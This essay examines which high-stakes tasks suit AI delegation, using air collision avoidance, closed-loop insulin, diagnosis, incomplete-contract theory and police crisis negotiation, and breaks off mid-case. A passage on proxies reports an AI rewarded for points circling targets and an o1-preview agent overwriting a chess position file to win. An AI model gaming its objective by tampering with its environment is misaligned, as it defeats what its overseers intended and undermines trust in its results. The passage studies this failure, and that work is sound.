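# Which high-stakes tasks can be delegated to AI: clear, unclear and changing objectives

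## The claim that clear goals suit machines and unclear goals need people

Delegating a task to an artificial intelligence (AI) system means letting it choose and carry out the steps towards someone else's aim. Many people who decide which tasks to delegate rely on the simple rule that tasks with clear goals suit machines and tasks with unclear goals need people. Versions of this rule have appeared in engineering, economics and military writing for decades.

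Two tasks show why this claim is appealing. In the first, a collision-avoidance system on an airliner tracks nearby traffic and issues an instruction to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close. The pilots, the passengers and the airline all want the aircraft to miss each other, and that won't change during the encounter. The second involves a police negotiator talking through a door to a father who has barricaded himself in with his children. The negotiator wants everyone to come out alive, but what the father wants and what else would count as a decent ending may become clear only as they talk, and may change over several hours.

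The strongest case for the rule starts from the premise that any decision rests on some ranking of outcomes. If the person delegating can fix that ranking before the task begins, one human judgment covers every later case, and a machine can apply it faster and more consistently than a person would. Otherwise, the argument goes, someone has to keep deciding during the task what counts as success, and only a person can do that.

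The *objective* of a task is what the person delegating it wants achieved, including the limits and trade-offs they would insist on if asked. The *specification* is the objective as written down or encoded for whoever does the work. When people call a goal clear, they usually mean that a specification can include everything important in the objective.

### From Fitts's list to cheap prediction

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that included eleven statements about what people and machines each did better. Engineers have argued over this "Fitts list" ever since. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints it in full. According to the list, the machines of the day were better at reacting quickly, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information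 briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, calculating, and doing many things at once. People were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, keeping large amounts of information for long periods, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment.

Some of this is now badly out of date. Computers are clearly better than people at storing large amounts of information. Fitts and his co-authors partly expected such changes, since they added that they could not foresee what machines people would build. The list also compares abilities and has no entry about goals.

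A criticism of the list came closer to the modern rule. In 1987 the psychologist James Reason raised a paradox as an objection: if someone can describe a task exactly, a machine should do it, and if nobody can, the task falls to the "ill-defined flexibility of a human being". Fitts had taken a different view in 1962, arguing that failure to build a machine for a human function shows only how little psychologists understand that function. On this view, the human column lists functions that nobody has yet worked out how to build a machine for, and it should shrink over time.

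Economists later supplied a mechanism. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction Machines*, treated AI as a technology for prediction and argued that better prediction raises the value of judgment. A forecast of rain is little use to someone who does not know how much they mind getting wet. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, applied the idea to armed forces. When a good becomes cheaper, they note, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheap bread widens the market for butter. They divide a decision into four parts:

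- **Data:** information about the world.
- **Prediction:** filling in what the data leave out, such as what an object is or what will happen next.
- **Judgment:** determining which outcomes are valuable, which they also call the specification of payoffs.
- **Action:** carrying out the choice.

In collision avoidance, engineers and regulators decide long before any flight how many needless climbs are worth accepting to prevent one collision. Goldfarb and Lindsay call such judgment prespecified, meaning that someone can define precisely, in advance, when the machine should take each action. Their medical example shows that not all judgment can be prespecified. Some diagnoses lead directly to a treatment, but patients with diabetes, depression or hypertension have different needs, so a doctor has to make a new judgment with each prediction.

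The popular rule leaves out half of their scheme, which also takes account of how much data is available.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Automation advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation risk (targeting error) |
| **Difficult judgment** | Human-machine teaming (intelligence and planning) | Human advantage (strategy and command) |

A weapon with exact orders and poor data sits in the top right cell, and it may fire on noncombatants. So a clear goal is not enough for safe automation, even on the account that best supports the rule. A 2022 news release from Georgia Tech, where Lindsay was then a professor, describes a civilian case from the top left cell. The mining company Rio Tinto runs self-driving trucks where maps and traffic data are abundant and predictable, and people rarely need to step in unless something blocks the road.

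### Two claims in one

The entries in that table are comparative advantages in the economic sense. One party can be worse than another at everything and still have a comparative advantage in the work where it lags least. People can therefore have a "human advantage" in strategy even if they do it badly, and even if machines do it better, as long as the machines' lead in logistics is larger. Comparative advantage helps an organisation share out a fixed amount of work, but someone deciding who should talk to the man behind the door needs to know who would do it better.

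The rule combines two claims, that machines need clear goals and that people do better than machines when goals are unclear. Studies of AI systems failing at vague tasks can support the first claim but not the second, because people may fail at the same tasks just as often. Supporting the second claim requires evidence of how well people perform, preferably on the same cases.

Writers who favour human judgment give reasons to want that evidence. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, concede that judgment is hard, and harder still when lives depend on it. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, says stress, uncertainty and organisational pressure also threaten reliable decisions, especially when time is short. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that greater reliance on AI makes people more important in war, but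 in a passage reprinted by the website OODA Loop, they call the overall effect on decision-making "indeterminate".

The word "judgment" is also ambiguous, since it can mean having values or finding out what someone else's are. Agrawal and colleagues held that only people can supply judgment, because only people can express how much they value one result over another. This is plausible as a statement about where values come from. But the negotiator is not the source of the father's values either, and has to learn them by listening and asking. Whether a person or a machine is more skilled at this is an empirical question. Lindsay left room for machines to do some of this in the Georgia Tech release, asking when people would automate judgment and whether some components of it would be hard to automate. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), by the strategic theorist M.L.R.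 Smith, repeats the argument that judgment becomes more important as machine intelligence spreads. But Smith declines to define strategy as requiring human reasoning, and describes AI that already generates and evaluates courses of action, which is much more than the kind of prediction Goldfarb and Lindsay had in mind in 2020.

### What "clear" can mean

The claim that clear goals suit machines is ambiguous, because "clear" can refer to at least three properties. An objective is *specifiable* if someone can write it down precisely enough to act on. It is *verifiable* if someone can tell afterwards, easily and reliably, whether the work met it. It is *stable* if the success criterion written before the task is still right when the task ends.

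In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Karpathy writes that handwritten programs automate what people can specify, which is why bookkeeping and typing were early candidates for automation. Neural networks, which improve through training, automate what people can verify. Karpathy writes that this training requires a system to be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and have them scored automatically. A neural network can therefore learn a task that nobody knows how to do well, as long as good results can be recognised.

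Much of the work that nobody can reduce to instructions is still easy to check, and AI has improved quickly at it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and reports that expert reviewers rejected research papers produced by leading AI agents. For current systems, then, whether the results can be checked is a better guide to which tasks suit machines than whether the task can be fully specified.

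The stability of a goal gets less attention. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics of a task that bear on delegating it, including uncertainty, verifiability and subjectivity (how far success is a matter of preference), but whether the criterion for success will last is not among them. This matters because a system that has practised a million times against a score has learned to satisfy that score, and the practice is worth little if the person it serves no longer wants what the score measures.

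Each property can occur without the other two:

- **Specifiable only.** A cancer patient asks for whichever treatment gives the longest expected survival. A doctor can write that down as a number to maximise. Trials can compare treatments on average, but nobody can check afterwards whether this patient would have lived longer on another drug. And the patient may stop wanting survival at any price.
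- **Verifiable only.** A client commissions a logo, an example Tomašev and colleagues use for subjective tasks. The client can say yes or no to a draft at a glance, cannot write down beforehand what would earn the yes, and may want something soberer after seeing three playful versions. "Whatever the client approves" names the judge without describing the logo.
- **Stable only.** A hospice wants its patients to die with dignity. The staff hold to that aim before and after every death. They cannot turn it into a rule that covers all cases, and the person best placed to confirm that they succeeded has died.

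An opponent can also destroy stability on purpose. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that if AI becomes good at solving a given problem, "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem", for instance by pursuing aims that nobody anticipated. This possibility arises often in bargaining but hardly ever between two airliners, since both crews want to avoid a collision.

### Four things people call a change of goal

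When people say that the goal changed halfway through a task, they may mean any of four things, which have different consequences for delegation. Suppose the cancer patient above has a treatment plan, and a person or machine manages it to help the patient live as long as possible.

In the second month, a scan shows that the drug is not working, so the plan changes to a different drug. This is a **change of means**, because the patient's goal stays the same and only the treatment changes in response to the new facts.

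Before starting the new drug, the patient mentions that she is a violinist and would never accept nerve damage in her hands, a known side effect of some cancer drugs. This is a **disclosed goal**, one she had from the first day but hadn't stated because nobody had asked.

After half a year of treatment, she decides that time at home matters more to her than extra months of life. She did not think this at the start, and would have honestly said so if asked. This is a **revised goal** because she now values the outcomes differently.

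Later she is too ill to speak for herself. Her treatment now has a **disputed goal**, because her husband wants it to continue, her daughter wants it to stop, and both have a legitimate say.

A change in how to reach a goal is not an argument against delegating the task to AI if the criterion for success stays the same. The task only requires a delegate that can notice new facts and replan. Some machines cannot do that, but this is a lack of competence, and the same complaint would apply to an inattentive doctor.

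The problem with the violinist's hands was a flaw in the specification, for which its writer was responsible. A better interview on the first day would have caught it, and a human stand-in working from the same notes would have made the same mistake. But when people reveal what they care about only in conversation with someone they trust, the choice of delegate should take into account which one can get them to reveal more.

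Revised goals are a more serious obstacle. No interview could have recorded a preference the patient did not yet have, so any delegate that keeps to the original specification will end up working against her. The task therefore can't be handed over without further contact, but it could still go to a delegate that notices when her goals change and consults her again.

When people disagree about the goal, better performance does not help. A delegate who chooses between what the husband wants and what the daughter wants is making a decision that belongs to the two of them, or that should go through whatever procedure the hospital and the law provide. People can still delegate the parts that nobody disputes, such as pain relief.

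The four cases can look identical during the task. When a patient says "I don't want this any more", she might mean that she wants a gentler drug, that she is only now mentioning her hands, that she has changed her mind about living longer, or that her family is pressing her. Two questions help to tell these apart. The first is whether she still endorses the aim she gave on the first day. If she does, and nothing was missing from it, only the means need to change. Otherwise, the second question is whether she would have said the same thing on the first day if someone had asked. If she would have, that suggests a disclosed goal; if not, it suggests a revised one, though people don't always remember accurately what they used to want.

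### What makes a task high-stakes

Stakes depend on how severe the harm from a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how much time there is to correct course. Tomašev and colleagues cover the first two with "criticality", the importance of the task and the severity of failure, and "reversibility", the degree to which the effects can be undone. For example, sending an email is irreversible, unlike drafting one.

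Time to correct is the interval between the first sign of a problem and the resulting harm. It differs from the length of the task, which Tomašev and colleagues do list, because a nine-hour negotiation can be decided by one sentence. Severity, reversibility and time to correct also vary independently. A payroll error that underpays ten thousand nurses is severe, but the employer can repay them. A treatment plan aimed at the wrong objective can do severe and permanent damage, yet regular appointments leave weeks to catch the mistake.

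High stakes are not always a reason to prefer a person. When two aircraft are on a collision course, nobody has time to deliberate, which is a good reason to automate the warning. Human supervision does not remove the risk of failure either. The 1951 Fitts report urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when one broke down.

The damage a changing objective can do also depends on how much time there is to correct a mistake. If the cancer patient changes her goal, a delegate still pursuing the old one may put her through a week of unwanted treatment before her next appointment. The negotiator may have only seconds to notice a change in what the barricaded father wants.

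## Writing the objective down and finding what it leaves out

A specification records what the objective was at the start of a task. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the objective changed later. People writing a specification often find that they have not yet decided parts of the objective.

Take ambulance dispatch. "Get help to people quickly" is enough for a dispatcher who has worked in the same city for ten years, because she already knows most of what the sentence omits. A machine needs more, and so does a dispatcher in her first week. A usable specification has seven parts:

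- **Outcome:** the result the person delegating wants. Here, patients get treatment while it can still help them.
- **Measure:** the quantity that shows how far the outcome has come about, such as the share of urgent calls that an ambulance reaches within eight minutes.
- **Limits:** what the delegate may not do, however much it would improve the measure. It may not leave a whole district without an ambulance, for instance.
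- **Trade-offs:** how much of one good thing to give up for another. Someone with a broken ankle can wait a while so that a crew stays free for a cardiac arrest, but for how long?
- **Time horizon:** the period over which results count. A dispatcher who answers for each call separately will always send the nearest ambulance, while one who answers for the whole night may hold one back.
- **Conditions for stopping:** the events that end the task or return it to a person, such as a flood that makes the road map useless.
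- **Who may change it:** perhaps the medical director, and not a shift manager whose bonus depends on the eight-minute figure.

Limits and trade-offs are easy to confuse. A limit must never be broken, while a trade-off allows a breach if the gain is large enough. If the objective doesn't specify which applies, the choice is left to the delegate. Suppose an ambulance service doesn't want to leave a district without an ambulance. If it writes this as a penalty of 50 points, the delegate will empty the district whenever doing so gains more than 50 points. If it writes an absolute ban, the delegate will keep the last ambulance parked in a quiet suburb even when someone just across the district boundary stops breathing.

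### How costs become a decision table in collision avoidance

The airliner system from the opening example has an unusually complete specification. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Its successor is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which MIT Lincoln Laboratory calls "AI-informed" in *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025).

Engineers built TCAS out of rules. It projects both flight paths forward in straight lines, assumes the pilot will respond after five seconds, and picks the gentlest instruction that keeps the aircraft far enough apart. Over the years engineers added many more rules, and the reasons for some of them got lost. Nobody could tell from the rules how many false alarms the designers would accept to prevent one collision.

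The designers of ACAS X wrote down costs instead and had a computer work out the rules. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the procedure. For instructions to climb or descend, it works like this:

1. The designers describe an encounter with five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous instruction, and the time left until the aircraft are no longer apart horizontally.
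2. They model what could happen next. In the model, the other aircraft speeds up or slows down at random and the pilot takes a variable time to respond.
3. They attach a large cost to a collision and smaller costs to issuing an instruction, strengthening it, or reversing it from climb to descend.
4. A computer works backwards from the moment of collision. It knows what each final state costs. For one step earlier, it calculates the average cost of each action, weighting every possible next state by its probability, and keeps the cheapest action. Then it does the same for the step before that. Engineers call this method *dynamic programming*.
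5. The result is a table with the expected cost of every action in every situation. In flight, the sensors leave some doubt about which situation applies, so the system averages over the likely ones and issues the cheapest instruction.

To illustrate the table with invented numbers, suppose a near-collision has a penalty of 1,000, an instruction has a penalty of 1 and a reversal has a penalty of 5. An action's expected penalty is the sum of these penalties, each multiplied by its probability.

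| Situation | Wait | Climb now | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other aircraft will almost certainly pass clear (0.01% risk of a near-collision either way) | 0.1 | 1.1 | Wait |
| The other aircraft is approaching from below (3% risk without a climb, 0.1% with one) | 30 | 2 | Climb |
| Both are at the same altitude and the other may go either way. Waiting means a later instruction and a 0.1% risk. Climbing now means a 0.05% risk and a 40% chance of a reversal | 2 | 3.5 | Wait |
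| It is too late for any instruction to help | 1,000 | 1,001 | Wait |

Katz and colleagues show the last two patterns in a simplified version of the real logic. When the aircraft are nearly level, it waits to issue an advisory until the other aircraft's direction becomes clear. It issues no advisory when neither a climb nor a descent could prevent the collision.

The third row depends on the weights. If the penalty for a near-collision is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the penalty is 11 for waiting and 8 for climbing, so the system should climb at once. The aircraft and the risks are the same in both cases, and the choice between 1,000 and 10,000 is a value judgment.

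Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson explain in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that they first optimised ACAS X for safety and fewer alerts, and later had to retune it to meet other operational requirements. According to Katz and colleagues, the tuning took 15 months of testing and adjustment, and the balance had to satisfy regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations. Some requirements never fitted into the original costs, so the system adds them during the lookup, for example as an extra cost on descending when the aircraft is already low.

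In the 293,101 simulated encounters in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), ACAS X improved on TCAS, issuing 52% fewer alerts and 46% fewer reversals.

To measure safety, engineers mostly count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. This count is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the objective. Fewer than one in ten of these events would be an actual collision, but by counting them engineers avoid modeling the exact shape of each aircraft. The distances suit crewed aircraft, and researchers have proposed smaller ones for small drones.

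Even with a specification like this, a system can do everything required of it and the aircraft it protects can still collide. In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., and Katz and colleagues write that TCAS performed as intended. They see the accident as a reason to finish the version of ACAS X for helicopters.

### A specification that the user can adjust

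Closed-loop insulin delivery is another high-stakes task with a numerical specification. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In a closed-loop system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm predicts future levels, and a pump adjusts the insulin dose. Low glucose can make someone lose consciousness within hours, and years of high glucose damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves.

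*Clinical Targets for Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data Interpretation* (Battelino et al., 2019) presents an international consensus that most adults with diabetes should spend more than 70% of the day between 70 and 180 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood, less than 4% below 70, and less than 1% below 54. The targets make a trade-off by allowing less time for low readings than for high ones, because low glucose is the more urgent danger.

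Trials show that automated systems can do well on this target. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown and colleagues, 2019) assigned 168 people to either a closed-loop system or a pump and sensor that they managed themselves. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% with the closed loop and stayed at 59% without it. *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar system on 319 adults. Over 13 weeks, time in range rose from 48% to 64% with automated delivery and from 51% to 52% in the comparison group.

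The right glucose target varies from person to person and over the course of a day. The consensus sets a lower and narrower range in pregnancy, and allows more high readings in frail older people, for whom a low is especially dangerous. Exercise lowers glucose, so the designers of several systems planned for it by letting the wearer switch to a higher target before a run. In most systems the wearer also has to announce meals, because the algorithm can't detect that they are about to eat.

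### Diagnosis has an answer key and treatment doesn't

Both of these tasks have formulas. Diagnosis is harder to reduce to rules, but a test of it can still define success exactly, as naming the correct disease.

In October 2026 researchers at Microsoft published a study in *Science* of the AI system MAI-DxO. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes how the system simulates a panel of clinical experts, decides what to ask about the patient's history, orders tests based on the answers, and revises its hypotheses as it goes. In the study, a separate language model held the case file and disclosed a finding only when the system or a physician asked for it.

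According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. The benchmark also put a price on each examination, and a version of MAI-DxO that spent less on tests still scored 81% on the hard cases.

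*AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) objected that an earlier version of the study barred physicians from using textbooks or consulting colleagues, and that 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions. In the 2026 figures, most of the gap remains even when physicians can use textbooks. But the study compared the system with individual physicians rather than specialist teams, so it doesn't address the objection about colleagues. It also used simulated cases, so it could not show whether patients would end up healthier. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

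Still, each case in the test had a correct answer before anyone asked the first question. By contrast, suppose the violinist with cancer must choose between a drug that offers her 14 months on average with a 30% chance of nerve damage in her hands, and another that offers 11 months with almost no chance of it. Even a perfect prediction of both outcomes wouldn't settle which drug is right for her, because that depends on what she wants, which may still change.

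The value of the diagnosis also depends on what she wants. If she has decided against further treatment, she may not want the biopsy that would identify her exact type of tumour, but a system scored on correct diagnoses would order it anyway.

Set side by side, the three tasks differ most in the bottom half of the specification:

| | Collision avoidance | Insulin delivery | Cancer treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
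| **Outcome** | The aircraft miss each other | Few complications and no dangerous lows | Whatever she values most |
| **Measure** | Near mid-air collisions | Time between 70 and 180 | Survival, symptoms or days at home, depending on the outcome |
| **Limits** | No descent close to the ground | No extra insulin when a low is coming | No nerve damage in her hands, once she has mentioned it |
| **Trade-offs** | Fixed costs for alerts and reversals | High readings against low ones | Length of life against quality, at a rate she may revise |
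| **Time horizon** | About a minute | Hours for a dose, years for complications | Unknown |
| **Conditions for stopping** | The danger has passed, and the pilot resumes the route | The sensor fails or the wearer takes over | She says so |
| **Who may change it** | Standards bodies and regulators | The wearer and the doctor, within approved settings | She may, and later whoever speaks for her |

### Why specifications resemble incomplete contracts

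Economists have studied why agreements to delegate work to other people always leave things out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies that research to AI. It compares a contract with a *reward function*, the formula that scores what an AI system does. The system learns to maximise this score.

In theory, a complete contract would state what the hired person receives for every action in every circumstance, making their interests match the employer's exactly. In practice, nobody can write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an order for 100 pounds of peas, to be delivered next Tuesday, for $200. This seemingly complete order leaves out that the buyer doesn't intend to pay for rotten peas and that the farmer doesn't intend to deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop.

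They argue that reward functions have gaps for mostly the same reasons:

- The writer did not think of the circumstance.
- The writer thought of it, but covering it would have cost too much effort.
- Nobody can describe or check the thing that matters well enough to put it in.
- The writer expects to know more later and leaves the gap on purpose, planning to renegotiate or to let a third party settle the matter.

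Leaving gaps in a specification on purpose can be good practice. A hospital that leaves the violinist's later wishes blank and schedules a monthly conversation about them will probably serve her better than one that guesses them on the first day, even though its specification is less complete.

Contracts also have gaps because a party may avoid raising a topic when doing so would reveal something that weakens their position. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this applies less directly to AI, since people do not bargain with a machine over its reward function. But when an AI acts among people who have secrets, those people can leave gaps in its instructions for the same reason.

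Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that earns points for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, since vases don't affect its score. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, although their contract doesn't mention vases either. Lawyers call an unwritten requirement like avoiding the vase an *implied term*. The worker knows that breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job, getting a bad reputation, or feeling guilty. If the two sides disagree about what the contract implies, a court can decide.

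A list of extra rules would not give the robot the same ability. If the boxes contain medical equipment for badly injured people, it doesn't matter if the vase breaks. But the vase may be sacred, and the injured people may believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. The person carrying the boxes learns from the surrounding community which of these applies. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will also need to consult norms from outside their reward function.

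Today's language models have a better chance of doing so than the box-carrying robot did. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, note that these models absorb many signals about norms from the text they train on. A current model would very likely know that vases are breakable and that their owners don't want them broken. Stanczak and colleagues still consider the contract between developers and models incomplete. Their example is a model that learns to write long answers because long answers score as more helpful, even when they don't help anyone.

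The comparison with contracts has limits for high-stakes work, because courts mostly act afterwards and mainly award money. That is adequate for a dispute over peas. When a father has barricaded himself in with his children, a judgment two years later helps only if the prospect of it changed how the delegate behaved at the time. A human negotiator fears dismissal, prosecution and lasting regret. Nobody has shown that a comparable fear restrains a machine, so its knowledge of the norm has to be enough to restrain it.

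When some parts of a job are easy to score and others are not, a strong reward for the easily scored parts draws effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers by test results gets more test preparation and less creative problem-solving. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to recommend repairs the car doesn't need. Economists who study contracts have shown that it can be better to weaken the reward for the measurable parts, or even to drop it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the same holds for AI. For example, a self-driving car with a strong reward for arriving early may neglect to let other drivers in, which is hard to score.

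### What happens to the attributes left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that a delegate can fall far short of achieving most of the value even when its specification covers most of what matters. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The delegate has a score that covers only some of the attributes, and it raises that score as far as possible.

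For example, suppose a hospital divides a budget of 12 among three attributes, which are survival, pain relief and time with family. The value of each is the square root of what it gets, so every extra unit adds less than the one before. The best division is 4 each, for a total value of 3 × √4 = 6.0. If the specification omits time with family, the delegate gives 6 each to survival and pain relief and nothing to time with family, and the total value falls to 2 × √6, or about 4.9.

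With logarithms instead of square roots, each halving of an attribute lowers utility by about 0.7, however little is left of it, so the final step is far worse than it was with square roots. The table follows a delegate that starts by allocating 8 units to time with family and gradually moves them to the two attributes in its specification, always splitting the rest of the budget evenly between those two.

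| Units left for time with family | Delegate's score (square roots) | True value (square roots) | True value (logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.02 | 4.9 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Approaching 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 | Falls without limit |

The delegate's score rises all the way down the table, while the true value rises at first and then falls. Anyone who tried the system briefly would see both improve and conclude that the specification was good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in a model of a system that recommends videos or posts, whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of the four the score includes, users and designers together end up worse off than at the start.

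The loss has no limit under two conditions. The first is that, for any level of value, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set, so pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. The second is that lowering at least one omitted attribute can reduce value without limit. The square-root example fails the second condition because the third attribute cannot fall below zero, and reaching zero removes only the value it contributed. The logarithmic example meets both because the logarithm falls without limit as the attribute approaches zero. When both conditions hold, the loss is unlimited however the delegate optimises and whichever attributes the specification includes, as long as it omits at least one.

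The proof is a warning about extremes, because it assumes a delegate that optimises completely, which few real systems do. The result also depends on the starting point. With square roots, a hospital that had spent all 12 units on time with family would have a total value of 3.5, so even the incomplete specification would improve things. And a delegate with few options can't do much damage to what its specification omits. ACAS X can only issue instructions about climbing, descending and, in some versions, turning, for about a minute, so it has little opportunity to sacrifice passengers' comfort. A delegate that plans someone's care for a year has many ways to take resources from the things nobody wrote down. In high-stakes tasks, the omitted attributes also tend to be ones that can fall very low, because some of them are things like a child's life.

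Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. One is to require the delegate to leave every unmentioned attribute as it was. Any gain in the score is then a real gain, but the delegate has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed. The other is for the person to watch the results and regularly revise the score to include the attributes that matter most at the time. This works if the delegate doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The long tuning of ACAS X resembles the second remedy, with the advantage that the engineers could do it in simulations before any passengers were on board. A siege negotiator's employer can't use this remedy in the same way, because the siege can't be paused every few minutes to adjust the weights.

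### Clear proxies for the wrong goal

The specifications discussed so far left something out. A specification can also be precise and easy to check but describe the wrong goal, and the rule about clear goals doesn't prevent this.

In a well-known example, many US hospitals chose patients for a programme of extra care using an algorithm that predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost in the following year. Every billing system records cost, and sicker people generally cost more to treat. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted cost accurately for both groups, but less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. The paper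 estimated that correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected for extra help from 18% to 47%.

The proxy failed because the link between cost and need varied from person to person. Near mid-air collisions are a better proxy for real collisions, partly because two aircraft can't hit each other without first coming close, whoever is on board.

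The delegate can also cause a failure by satisfying the measure in a way the writer never considered. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a system that OpenAI rewarded in 2016 for points in a boat-racing video game. It learned to circle around the targets that gave points without ever finishing the race. That system had no concept of a race, but more recent systems that do have one can still fail in this way. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) told AI agents to win against a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. In some runs, OpenAI's o1-preview model overwrote the file that recorded the position of the pieces to give itself a winning position, and the engine resigned.

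Nothing important depended on that game. But the model wrote in its reasoning that the task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly. It had enough knowledge of chess to recognise the implied requirement to play fairly, but did not treat it as binding. A system's ability to state a norm is therefore poor evidence that it will follow that norm when its instructions leave it out.

### Signs that a specification is incomplete

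No check can prove that a specification is complete, but several signs show that one is not. Some are visible before the task starts:

- **Someone can describe a perfect score that they would hate.** Ask the people affected to invent one. If a dispatcher can reach every urgent call within eight minutes by reclassifying the slow ones as not urgent, the specification needs a limit.
- **Two limits can conflict and nobody has ranked them.** "Never enter the house without consent" and "never leave a child in danger" are both reasonable, until a child is in danger inside the house.
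- **Two competent readers choose different actions in the same case.** Each is filling a gap with their own assumptions. The difference between their answers usually shows where it is.
- **The proxy means different things for different people.** Hospitals could have compared how ill Black and white patients with the same predicted cost were before they used the algorithm to select anyone.
- **Nobody has permission to change it.** The first serious surprise will then lead either to improvised changes or to a delegate that carries on regardless.

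Others appear only once the work is under way:

- **The score improves while complaints increase.** The delegate may already be in the lower half of the table above, taking resources from something that matters. Complaints are useful here because people can make them about things that nobody thought to measure.
- **Staff keep overriding the delegate for similar reasons.** Each override is evidence of a rule that they apply and the specification lacks.
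- **The list of exceptions keeps growing.** A few are normal, as with the extra costs in ACAS X. If every month brings new ones on unrelated subjects, the writer has probably chosen the wrong outcome or the wrong measure.

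## How goals change during police de-escalation and crisis negotiation

Once someone has written down an objective, they can check whether it stays the same as the work proceeds. Police encounters with people in crisis look like a hard test, because an officer who starts by asking a man his name may be trying to save his life ten minutes later. *De-escalation* means using communication, time and distance to lower the risk of violence. *Crisis negotiation* means police negotiating with a person who is suicidal, barricaded or holding hostages. Trainers in both fields have written down what they teach, and researchers have studied recordings of real negotiations.

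### Five steps that officers repeat when the facts change

The Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), a US policing organisation, developed a de-escalation course called Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT). The course is mainly about people who are unarmed or who have a weapon other than a gun. The Police Executive Research Forum's *Critical Decision-Making Model* (2018) teaches officers a procedure with five steps:

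1. **Collect information.** Officers ask what they know about the person and the place, and what else they need to know.
2. **Assess the situation, threats and risks.** They ask whether they have to act at once, consider what the person intends and is able to do, and form a working strategy.
3. **Consider police powers and agency policy.** They check what the law and their department allow, and whether this is a police matter at all.
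4. **Identify options and determine the best course of action.** They ask what exactly they are trying to achieve, and whether they can wait.
5. **Act, review and re-assess.** They carry out the plan and ask whether it worked.

The pocket card *Critical Decision-Making Model (CDM)* tells officers who haven't resolved the situation to go back to step 1 and "re-spin" the model. A pass through the model can take seconds, and an officer who faces an immediate threat may act straight away.

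Each time officers repeat the procedure, they ask again what they are trying to achieve, so the answer can change. The procedure's core of police ethics, the agency's values, proportionality and the sanctity of all human life stays the same, and the Police Executive Research Forum's *Background on PERF's Critical Decision-Making Model* rules out any action that goes against it.

The working strategy, which comes between the fixed core and the changing plan, has six aims. Officers should minimise the risk to the victim, the public and the subject (the person they are dealing with), keep themselves safe, allow for a safe arrest and preserve evidence. These aims can conflict. PERF tells officers to prioritise their strategy but does not say how much danger an officer should accept to avoid harming the subject.

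The course illustrates re-spinning with a real case. In March 2016 Josh Hilling, a police officer in a small town outside Cincinnati, stopped a man walking along a highway. The man had no identification, and after giving one name he started to give another. Then he came at Hilling with a knife, and Hilling pushed him away and shot him once. The wounded man kept hold of the knife and repeatedly asked Hilling to kill him.

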